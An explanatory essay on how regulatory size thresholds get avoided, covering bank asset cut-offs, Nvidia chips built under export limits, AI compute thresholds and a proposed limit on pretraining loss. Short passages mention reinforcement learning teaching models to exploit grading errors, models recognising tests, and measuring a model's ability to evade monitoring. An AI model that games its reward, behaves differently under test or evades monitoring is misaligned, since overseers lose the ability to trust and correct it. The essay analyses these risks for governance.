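In 2019, regulators replaced the general $50 billion threshold with new ones at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (Cleveland Fed, 2026) compares the periods before and after the change, using data from 2016 to 2023. Before it, about three-quarters of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were at or below $50 billion. Afterwards this bunching eased, and the share of banks that grew past $50 billion roughly doubled. New bunching appeared below $100 billion and, more weakly,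 below $250 billion. Drift can't easily explain why the bunching moved when the thresholds did.

The cost that caused this was small for banks of this size. According to the Cleveland Fed, Alvero and colleagues estimated that Dodd-Frank cost a bank just above $50 billion about $4 million a year, of which only $1 million came from the duties that began at $50 billion. But giving up the growth that would take a bank over the threshold can cost even less.

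Marsh and Jacobs, writing for the Kansas City Fed, found that some banks near a threshold grew more slowly while others grew faster, mostly by merging with other banks. A bank that intends to double in size has little reason to stop at $49 billion just to stay below a threshold.

Few banks are near the highest thresholds, which limits the statistical evidence. Only six banks had between $600 billion and $800 billion in assets from 2020 to 2023, so the Cleveland Fed did not test the $700 billion threshold. Even at $100 billion, four banks crossed upwards before the reform and five after it, a difference too small to interpret.

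### Chips designed for an export limit

The clearest AI case concerns hardware. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that had both links to other chips carrying at least 600 gigabytes a second and a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's A100 could perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

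Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processing score but slower links, at 400 gigabytes a second. It then modified its newer H100 in the same way to make the H800, which DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. Slower links are a handicap when thousands of chips train one model together, but engineers can reduce the effect by organising the work so that less data moves between chips.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department removed the condition on links, which restricted both chips. It also added limits on processing power per square millimetre of silicon, to stop companies avoiding the rule with small, dense chips. In outline, a lower tier of controls began at a score of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 and had a density of about 2.9.

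| Chip | Links, gigabytes a second | Processing score | Limit it was designed to stay under |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | None |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | Links of 600 (2022 rule) |
| H100 | 900 | About 15,800 | None |
| H800 | 400 | About 15,800 | Links of 600 (2022 rule) |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | Score of 2,400 (2023 rule) |

This was substitution, since Nvidia changed the product and reported its specifications correctly. Nvidia said openly that the A800 met the government's test, so no statistical estimate is needed to detect it. The later H20 had about 15% of the H100's processing power, which the rule measured, but its memory could supply data faster, at 4 terabytes a second against 3.35, and the rule did not measure that. Memory speed often limits how quickly a finished model can answer users, so the H20 was much better at running finished models than its score suggested.

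In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and based the requirement on the speed of the chip's memory and links. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and supply orders it could no longer use. The government began granting licences that August, and President Trump said Nvidia would pay the government 15% of the revenue from those sales.

A rule in January 2026 allowed officials to consider licences for China case by case if a chip scored below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6.5 terabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, with a score of about 15,800, qualified, as did AMD's MI325X, with about 20,900. AMD had released the MI325X in 2024, so regulators seem to have set the limits to fit existing products, even though the chip's score alone would make it look like another one designed to fit a limit.

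Chip makers are better placed than model developers to aim just below a threshold. They can set the speed of a link exactly, they sell the same design many thousands of times, and exceeding the limit can shut them out of an entire national market.

### Models near 10^25 and 10^26

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite estimates that about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 FLOP by April 2025, and two had used more than 10^26. They forecast 103 to 306 models above the 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028 (median 165), and 45 to 148 above the 10^26 threshold (median 81).

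These counts can't identify developers that shrank a model or changed their accounting to avoid a legal duty, because they record only the estimated compute of released models. Comparing the forecasts with later counts won't reveal much either. Kumar and Manning note that regulation might discourage companies from releasing models above a threshold, but their forecast range for the 10^25 threshold is so wide that the total would still fall within it if a third of the expected models were missing.

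The first obstacle to a bunching estimate would be the small number of models. Suppose 30 models are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 5×10^24 and 5×10^25. On average, between one and two of them would fall within 10% below the European threshold. Four or more would fall in that range by chance about one time in twenty, so a researcher who found three would have learned almost nothing. A single developer could also produce the whole cluster by releasing several variants of one model.

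Errors in the compute figures make this worse. With an error of up to 30% in either direction, a model that used 9.5×10^24 FLOP could be recorded at anywhere from about 6.7×10^24 to 1.2×10^25, so it could fall on either side of the threshold. In a simulation of their French model, Garicano and colleagues found that the rule's effects became almost impossible to see once typical errors in firm size reached a factor of about 1.6. Outside estimates of a secretive developer's compute can easily be that far off.

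The gaps between successive models are also large. Kumar and Manning cite growth in training compute of 4–5 times a year. A developer that goes from 4×10^25 operations to 2×10^26 passes California's threshold without being close to it, much like a bank that passes $50 billion through a merger. In the invented example at the start of this section, only developers within 10% of the threshold had any reason to stop. If few plans fall in that range, there will be little bunching even if every developer responds as the theory predicts.

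Researchers would also struggle to say what the distribution should look like without the law. Garicano and colleagues could assume a power law for firms, but Kumar and Manning found no standard distribution that clearly fits past training compute. Kumar and Manning's data come from Epoch AI's list of notable models, which includes models that were, for example, very expensive, widely used or the best of their time. A modest model that a developer deliberately kept below 10^25 FLOP might not be on the list.

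For these reasons, a chart of AI models that looks smooth, or that shows a small cluster just below a threshold, would be weak evidence about whether developers avoid the thresholds.

A useful test would need compute figures for models below the threshold as well as above it. The European duty to notify applies only to developers that expect to reach 10^25 operations, so it produces no record of a model that stopped at 9×10^24. Regulators could ask for a short report from a lower level, such as 3×10^24, giving the compute planned at the start, the final figure and the reason for any large difference. Chip-hours could serve as a check, as payroll records did in France. If the reported operations cluster below the threshold and the chip-hours don't, developers are probably relabelling.

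Even with good records, there may be too few models at any one time for a reliable estimate. Following the same developers through a change in the law would be more informative. If the Commission raised its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, for instance, developers that had been holding models just below the old threshold should start to cross it, as banks did at $50 billion. Developers whose models were there by coincidence should carry on as before.

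## Why can training compute stop tracking capability once rules depend on it?

A complete and honest count of operations helps a regulator only if more training compute still means a more capable model. Legislators chose their thresholds by looking at models that developers had mostly built before these laws existed. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas explained why evidence from before a policy can mislead once the policy is in force.

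### The Lucas critique

Lucas's paper, *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*, was about the large statistical models that governments then used to compare policies. Economists estimated the models' equations from past data, then used them to predict the effects of a new policy.

Lucas objected that people decide how much to spend, invest or produce partly by what they expect the government to do. The equations therefore summarise decisions people made under the old policy. A new policy changes people's expectations and therefore their decisions, which changes the numbers in the equations. The predictions can then be wrong even if the equations fitted the past perfectly.

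Household spending was one of Lucas's examples. Suppose most past changes in income were lasting, and households spent 90 cents of each extra dollar. A government planning a one-off payment of $1,000 would expect them to spend $900. But households that know the payment won't come again may spread it over ten years and spend only about $100 in the first. The 90-cent figure was correct for lasting raises, which made up most of the old data.

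Lucas went further than Goodhart's law by explaining why a change of policy would alter regularities like this one. A new policy can give people reasons to act differently, even if nobody targets an indicator or misleads a regulator. A regularity can survive if the policy gives people no such reason. Lucas's remedy was to estimate the things a policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and use them to work out what people would choose under the new rule. This is harder for AI because the technology is also changing quickly.

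### Four ways to improve a model

A developer can make a model more capable by doing more pretraining, adding reinforcement learning, finding better algorithms or letting the finished model work longer on each answer. A simple formula with invented numbers combines them:

capability = 10 × log10(A × (P + 5R)) + 5 × log10(I)

P is the number of pretraining operations and R is the number of reinforcement learning operations. A is algorithmic efficiency and I is the inference compute used per answer, both starting at 1. The 5 in front of R means that one reinforcement learning operation helps as much as five pretraining operations. The law's measure is P + R, which leaves out A and I.

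Suppose a developer has pretrained a model with 8×10^25 operations, has used no reinforcement learning, and wants to raise the model's score by 3 points. A law then introduces duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and meeting those duties costs $5 million.

| Way to gain 3 points | Operations the law counts | Cost before the law | Cost under the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the pretraining | 1.6×10^26 | $50 million | $55 million |
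| Add 1.6×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning | 9.6×10^25 | $52 million | $52 million |
| Double algorithmic efficiency | 8×10^25 | $53 million | $53 million |
| Quadruple inference compute | 8×10^25 | $60 million | $60 million |

Before the law, the developer doubles its pretraining compute to gain 3 points. If every developer did the same, a regulator would conclude that gaining 3 points takes twice the compute. Under the law, reinforcement learning is the cheapest option, and the developer gains the same 3 points while adding only a fifth to the counted total. The formula hasn't changed, but the relation the regulator estimated no longer holds because it depended on developers choosing pretraining.

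The law has this effect only because the options cost nearly the same. If every alternative cost at least $60 million, the developer would pay the $5 million and continue pretraining. Reinforcement learning can also replace only so much pretraining because, as Epoch AI points out, it works well only on a strong pretrained model. The factor of 5 would shrink if the developer cut pretraining too far.

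Real models have shown large gains of this kind. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o with less than 10% more compute. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, although part of the gain came from letting o1 work longer on each question. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. A law that adds up all operations gives those used for reinforcement learning the same weight as those used for pretraining.

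### How quickly a fixed threshold drifts

Even if no developer responded to the law, better algorithms would reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that this amount falls about sixfold a year. If a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today, then after t years it needs

10^26 ÷ 6^t

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, matching a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would take about 1.7×10^25 FLOP after one year. The requirement would drop below 10^25 when 6^t reaches 10, where t is in years. That takes log(10) ÷ log(6) = 1.29 years, or a little over 15 months. A model that the American state laws would cover today could therefore have an equally capable successor below even the European threshold by early 2028.

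To get the sixfold figure, Ho and colleagues first combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They then compared Meta models of different sizes built with the same methods, which showed how much capability rises with compute alone. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Among leading models, capability at a fixed amount of compute rose by 0.297 units a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6.

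The estimate depends heavily on which of Meta's three model families is used. Llama 2 gives a fourfold yearly gain and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. Compounded over three years, a fourfold yearly gain reduces the compute needed by a factor of 64, and a twentyfold gain by a factor of 8,000. The method also assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, which Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test.

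Other studies measure algorithmic progress differently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) follows the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. It finds efficiency gains of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023–2025, including gains from reinforcement learning and other later training, compared with about threefold in earlier work on pretraining alone. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that, apart from the adoption of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, the core learning algorithm has improved by only about 30% a year since 2018. It attributes most of the remaining progress to sources such as better data and distillation.

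| Yearly gain | What the estimate covers | Compute needed after one year | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Core learning algorithm | 7.7×10^25 | Nearly 9 years |
| 3 times | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3.3×10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | Leading models | 1.7×10^25 | 15 months |
| 16 times | Most efficient models, low estimate | 6.3×10^24 | 10 months |
| 60 times | Most efficient models, high estimate | 1.7×10^24 | 7 months |

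A regulator who wants to know how little compute could produce a dangerous model should focus mainly on the most efficient models. Ho and colleagues also estimated the efficiency gain for these, at about ninefold a year. However, some of the savings are available only to followers, who can distil a small model with little compute once someone has built a strong teacher model. The first developer to reach that capability has no such teacher, so the higher rates apply better to companies catching up than to the leading developers.

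### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically overestimated the compute, and Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, revealed the models' low compute use the same day.

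According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so the models were not below 10^26 merely because Anthropic had left out the later stages of training. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public information, revised an earlier guess of 3×10^26 for the Claude Opus 4 series. Nesov now thinks Anthropic used about half as much hardware as that guess assumed and did the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, which together would cut the number of operations about fourfold. Nesov also noted that the word "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26.

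Drift would easily explain the disclosure. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer can use less compute than last year and still release a better model.

These models could also be explained by a developer substituting other improvements for training compute to stay below SB 53's threshold. California's governor signed the law in September 2025, so Anthropic could have known the threshold when it planned many of them. A developer trying to stay below it would have put more effort into algorithms and reinforcement learning, and would have ended up with the same kind of model.

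Saving money gives a developer a reason to do the same thing, with or without a law. Suppose a model with 400 billion active parameters trains on 50 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2×10^26 operations. The developer distils it into a model half the size that performs equally well and trains on the same number of tokens, for another 6×10^25. At two operations per parameter per token, processing a quadrillion tokens for users takes 8×10^26 operations with the large model and 4×10^26 with the small one. The developer spends 6×10^25 to save 4×10^26, and the product it sells happens to be below the American threshold. (Without distillation or better algorithms, a smaller model usually has to train for longer to match a larger one, so the wish for cheap inference can also push training compute up.)

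The evidence favours drift and cost over avoidance of the law. Kaplan wrote that many of the models used considerably less than 10^26. A developer that only wanted to avoid the duties would do best to stop just below the threshold. Developers also began using more reinforcement learning before the state laws. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that its capability index began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The law may still have affected some decisions.

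Some of the most capable models are below 10^26, and for the regulator that matters more than the motive. 机器之心 also reports Kaplan's view that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any training run above that number, even if it did not limit the pace of its own research.

### Is compute still good enough for a first check?

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of Hooker's examples was Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which outperformed the year-old Falcon model with 180 billion. Llama 3 trained on more data, about 15 trillion tokens compared with Falcon's 3.5 trillion, but by the usual formula it still used only about a fifth as much compute. Hooker recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and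 combining them with other measures of risk.

In 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that lawmakers regulate companies instead of individual models, for example companies that spend above a certain amount on AI research and development. Epoch AI argues that regulators can't reliably calculate a new compute threshold, because nobody knows well how much reinforcement learning, distillation and synthetic data each add to capability, or how they interact. Regulators could adjust the threshold from time to time if only pretraining algorithms were improving.

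Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a rough measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that regulators should use compute only to pick out models that may be risky and deserve a closer look. Evaluations and risk assessments would then help determine which safeguards each model needs. The paper also argues that regulators should update the thresholds and add other metrics.

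Compute has practical advantages as a basis for rules. Developers decide roughly how much to use before training starts, auditors can check it afterwards, and the figure is comparable across companies, as Epoch AI acknowledges. A benchmark score isn't available until there is a model to test. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that large training runs are detectable because they need a lot of hardware and power, and that governments can restrict access to advanced chips. But Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on figures from the developers and have no independent technical way to verify them.

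These advantages remain in 2026, but compute works as a first check only if it misses few dangerous models. A weak model above the threshold creates a modest burden, because its developer files a notification and evaluators find nothing alarming, but a capable model below the threshold may never be examined closely. Anthropic's disclosure shows that a threshold of 10^26 now misses some frontier models. The European threshold of 10^25 is safer, and the Commission can also designate models below it. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, though, a threshold meant to mark a constant level of capability would have to fall by 83% every year.

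A lower threshold covers more developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 that a limit of 10^25 FLOPs would burden smaller companies, while large ones could absorb the cost more easily. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his objection and puts leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times the proposed limit. Anthropic's disclosure a few days later undercuts that comparison, since some frontier models used less than ten times the limit and may not have exceeded it at all. The concern about small companies is still reasonable, but lawmakers can address it by requiring only a short notification from them, or by reserving the heavier duties for companies with high revenue, as the American state laws do.

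Some experts want to raise the threshold instead. Ansari notes that Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 for the European one. A fixed threshold covers more models as companies build larger ones, and Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either handle the growing number or raise the threshold. Raising it keeps the number of regulated models manageable, but as algorithms improve, the threshold has to fall to keep covering the same capability. Legislators have to choose between these goals because a single threshold can't meet both.

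Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal looks stronger after the disclosure. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company's total research compute may therefore remain a useful sign that it can build frontier models, even when no single training run is large. A threshold based on that total would still miss a small company that copied the leaders' methods using little compute, and regulators would have to separate research compute from the compute that companies use to serve customers.

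## What would happen if pretraining loss became a limit on AI development?

The same amount of compute produces more capable models over time because better algorithms get more out of each operation, so a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. Pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text it hasn't seen, avoids that problem because it measures the result of pretraining rather than the amount of compute used. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this number and not cross them until they can monitor their models better.

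### Loss and perplexity

A pretrained model reads a text token by token and gives every possible next token a probability. The loss depends on the probabilities p it gave to the tokens that actually came next. It is the average of their negative natural logarithms over all N tokens:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Perplexity is e^L, so people also call the loss log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model that has read "I" gives "really" a probability of 20%, then "like" 50% and "chocolate" 10%. The negative logarithms are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30. The loss is their average, 1.54, and the perplexity is 4.6. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens.

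A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a computer can store likely tokens in short codes. Dividing the loss by ln 2 gives the number of bits needed per token. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 corresponds to 1.3 bits per token. OpenAI has since reached a loss of 0.76, which corresponds to 1.1 bits. Pachocki thinks most other AI techniques only make use of the intelligence that comes from training a better compressor.

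OpenAI measures loss on its own internal code. According to OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a web page of notes on that model, this code is a good test because they know it isn't on the internet. A model trained on the test text can score well from memory.

### The proposal and its author's caveats

KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the loss values that Pachocki associates with particular advances.

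| Model | Loss | Perplexity | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to long-open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

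Pachocki argues that benchmarks for particular tasks go out of date quickly, while the same loss scale has been informative for years. Earlier research partly supports this. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of data. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, and on some tasks they did no better than guessing until the loss fell below a certain value. But all these models shared the same body of training text, way of dividing it into tokens and basic design, and competing companies share none of these.

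David Manheim quotes the proposal's central paragraph in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Before anyone uses a model in the 0.68–0.70 range, developers would agree on how to evaluate such models and how to attack the safety arguments for them. They would also adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and commit not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Further limits would follow.

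He named several weaknesses himself. Each company measures loss on its own data, so the numbers aren't comparable. Nobody can tell from the loss which tasks a model can do. Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect the gains from training a model to reason, which happens after pretraining.

The last weakness is that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Some text is unpredictable even to a perfect predictor, so the floor is above zero. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.60, but only a seventh if the floor is 0.20.

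The post doesn't set the limit or the milestone, or name anyone to check compliance, as Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*. According to Manheim, three OpenAI employees replied to early critics that the post wasn't meant as a specific proposal.

### Why one company's 0.80 can equal another's 0.57

Companies use different tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose two models are tested on the same passage and each has a total error of 20 units, meaning that the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the actual tokens add up to 20. One tokeniser cuts the passage into 25 tokens and the other into 35.

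| | Total error | Tokens | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 25 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 20 | 35 | 0.57 |

The models predicted the passage equally well, but under a limit of 0.70 only model B's developer would have to stop. Manheim objected that Anthropic is in model B's position, because its tokeniser produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. The OpenAI employees answered that this was easy to adjust for, and they are right about the arithmetic. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens gives both models the same score, which is 0.20 if the passage has 100 characters.

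A common unit doesn't make losses comparable if the test texts differ, though. Code written to strict conventions is easier to predict than untidy code. Anthropic also used its own code to measure the loss curve it published in December. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that readers can therefore compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think an independent body could fairly easily build one test set for all the leading companies (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

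The tokeniser may have distorted comparisons even within OpenAI's curve. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokeniser cut the same code into 24 tokens instead of 25, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would score 0.95 instead of 0.91, so a real improvement could look like no change.

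### The sudden fall in 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the pretraining loss figures OpenAI had published for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The researchers fitted two connected straight lines, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. METR now puts the ratio at four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

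A developer at 0.76 would reach a limit of 0.70 in less than five months at the recent rate, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate.

The fast rate is based on less than a year of data. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how it was measured. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

A simpler explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then, around March 2026, released two years of research in one model. Anthropic's curve gives this some support. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities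 Index nor METR's capability index shows a similar break.

Three METR researchers hypothesized on December 5 that that mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use a long answer, as well as in how well they predict one token. Benchmarks usually let a model write at length before it answers, so scores can rise while the loss barely changes. If the researchers are right, a 0.05 drop in loss could come with a large capability gain in one year and a small one in another, and a regulator couldn't tell which from the loss alone.

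### Kaplan's evidence that loss misses reinforcement learning

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4 and welcomed the idea of shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objected to basing a limit on loss because it misses what reinforcement learning adds, developers can change it without changing capability, and a limit would push them to shift their effort into reinforcement learning.

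For the first objection, he compared models' loss with their scores on a capability index. oaoage gives the figures.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. A loss limit of 0.89 would have allowed o3 and stopped GPT-4.5, which was the weaker model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

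Pretraining loss is still useful despite these comparisons. GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, and neither had the reasoning training that OpenAI gave o1 and o3. Reinforcement learning needs a strong pretrained model, so a low loss is better evidence of what a developer could build next than of what its finished model can do.

Whether a limit on pretraining loss would slow AI development depends on how far reinforcement learning can improve a model without better pretraining. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build still more capable systems while the limit stayed in force. If gains from reinforcement learning run out before that point, the limit would hold back capabilities much more effectively.

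### Where the effort would go

Kaplan's objection implies that developers would turn to reinforcement learning if pretraining loss were limited. A compute law such as California's SB 53 counts the operations used for reinforcement learning, and it lets developers cross its threshold if they accept the duties that follow. A limit on pretraining loss would ignore those operations, and developers would not be allowed to cross it. A developer that reached the limit could still use better pretraining to make its models cheaper, but it would need other methods to make them more capable.

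According to oaoage, Anthropic warns that this shift to reinforcement learning could be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced, possibly because reinforcement learning rewards results, so a model can learn to exploit mistakes in the grading. Pretraining only rewards predicting text. If more reinforcement learning also made models harder to monitor, the limit would delay the milestone that was supposed to lift it. But developers were already moving in this direction for commercial reasons, so a later rise in reinforcement learning wouldn't by itself show that the limit had caused it.

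### How easily could a developer game the number?

Companies normally want a low loss, but under a limit they would want the measured loss to stay high while the model improved. Test questions leaking into the training data would then hurt the developer instead of helping it, because the leak would lower the measured loss and bring the developer to the limit early.

oaoage reports Anthropic's view that choices about how to set up training and how to format the test can shift the result. The way the loss averages errors is part of the problem, because it gives every token equal weight, however little that token matters to users. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.68 on 95% of the tokens and 1.50 on the other 5%. Its overall loss is 0.72, so it would pass under a limit of 0.70, even if the difficult tokens had no practical importance.

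In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman, another writer on AI safety, said perplexity is very easy to game because a developer could surely raise it while barely harming the capabilities the developer cares about. Manheim thought it was harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but agreed that a developer could quite easily sabotage its score on a particular dataset. Their disagreement is fairly small. Stein-Perlman is describing a company that sets out to cheat, and a limit that companies enforce on themselves doesn't protect against that.

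Larsen and colleagues propose that technical auditors read the training algorithms and data. The auditors could also train the model a little further to check for abilities the developer had hidden. They argue that blatant cheating would probably be discovered, and that the companies could then amend the standard. They consider a loss limit harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, because it at least involves a definite number.

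Some cases would be hard even for a good auditor. A developer might change its tokeniser, or train a model to predict several tokens at once instead of only the next one. Either change could raise the measured loss and also have a sound technical purpose. The auditor would have to decide whether the change was substitution or drift, and the developer's own engineers might disagree about which it was.

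### Progress that developers find but don't use

Even if every company obeyed the limit, researchers could keep discovering better pretraining methods. Larsen and colleagues count this as one of the main drawbacks. Another company could steal the methods, or a developer could apply them all at once when the limit ended.

If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a one-year limit would leave developers with enough unused progress to train as if they had roughly six times as many chips. After two years, the factor would be about 36. The true figures would probably be lower, because developers test many improvements by training larger models, and the limit would stop some of those runs.

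Larsen and colleagues answer that a later jump does net harm only if it outweighs the time gained, and that companies could lift the limit gradually. They add that almost every way of slowing AI leaves some capacity to speed it up later. Companies that moved chips from research to other work, for instance, could move them back. They conclude that the proposal would be good even as it stands, though less good than other ways to slow development, and they would much prefer a version that also restricted work on pretraining algorithms.

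Stein-Perlman thinks limits on what companies may train are the wrong approach, because the research behind the models would continue. He would rather cap the compute companies use or, failing that, make them wait before deploying new models. He also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume, which is a problem for any limit that ends at a safety milestone. Manheim considers a rule about pretraining alone fundamentally insufficient and would stop all training until there are agreed rules.

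### Anthropic's alternative

Before Anthropic replied, Don't Worry About the Vase had complained that the company preferred capability tests but hadn't named a concrete metric. Kaplan's reply proposes using several measures together, which oaoage summarises as covering a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic also intends to share data with OpenAI and others.

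The last of these builds on an earlier Anthropic post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. In that post, Anthropic also announced plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems.

This combination would capture gains from reinforcement learning, and a test of whether a model can evade monitoring measures the danger that worries both companies much more directly than loss does. But a low score on such a test can mean that the model is incapable, that the testers didn't try hard enough or that the model recognised the test. The last two problems affect loss less, because it comes from a plain calculation on a model that has not yet had reinforcement learning. That is a good reason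 to keep loss among the measures, which Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" allows.

By early December 2026 the two companies had published their curves, but the industry had not agreed on a limit, a milestone or a referee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called Pachocki's post the most important thing the company had published in a while. Abu-Fadel notes that this doesn't make it company policy. Altman also linked the post to a White House accord in which AI companies had agreed to establish safety standards, and suggested that discussing perplexity could help.

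## How does commercial competition distort leaderboards and launch benchmarks?

Commercial competition usually encourages developers to seek high scores, because customers, journalists and investors notice the model with the highest score. A limit on pretraining loss would instead make developers want their measured number to look unimpressive. A developer can raise a score by improving the model, but also by choosing which version to test, how to test it and which results to publish.

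### How a preference leaderboard works

The best-known public leaderboard is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a close relative of the Elo system in chess. If models A and B have ratings S_A and S_B, then

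P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A) ÷ 400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead should win 51%. A computer finds the ratings that make all the recorded votes most probable.

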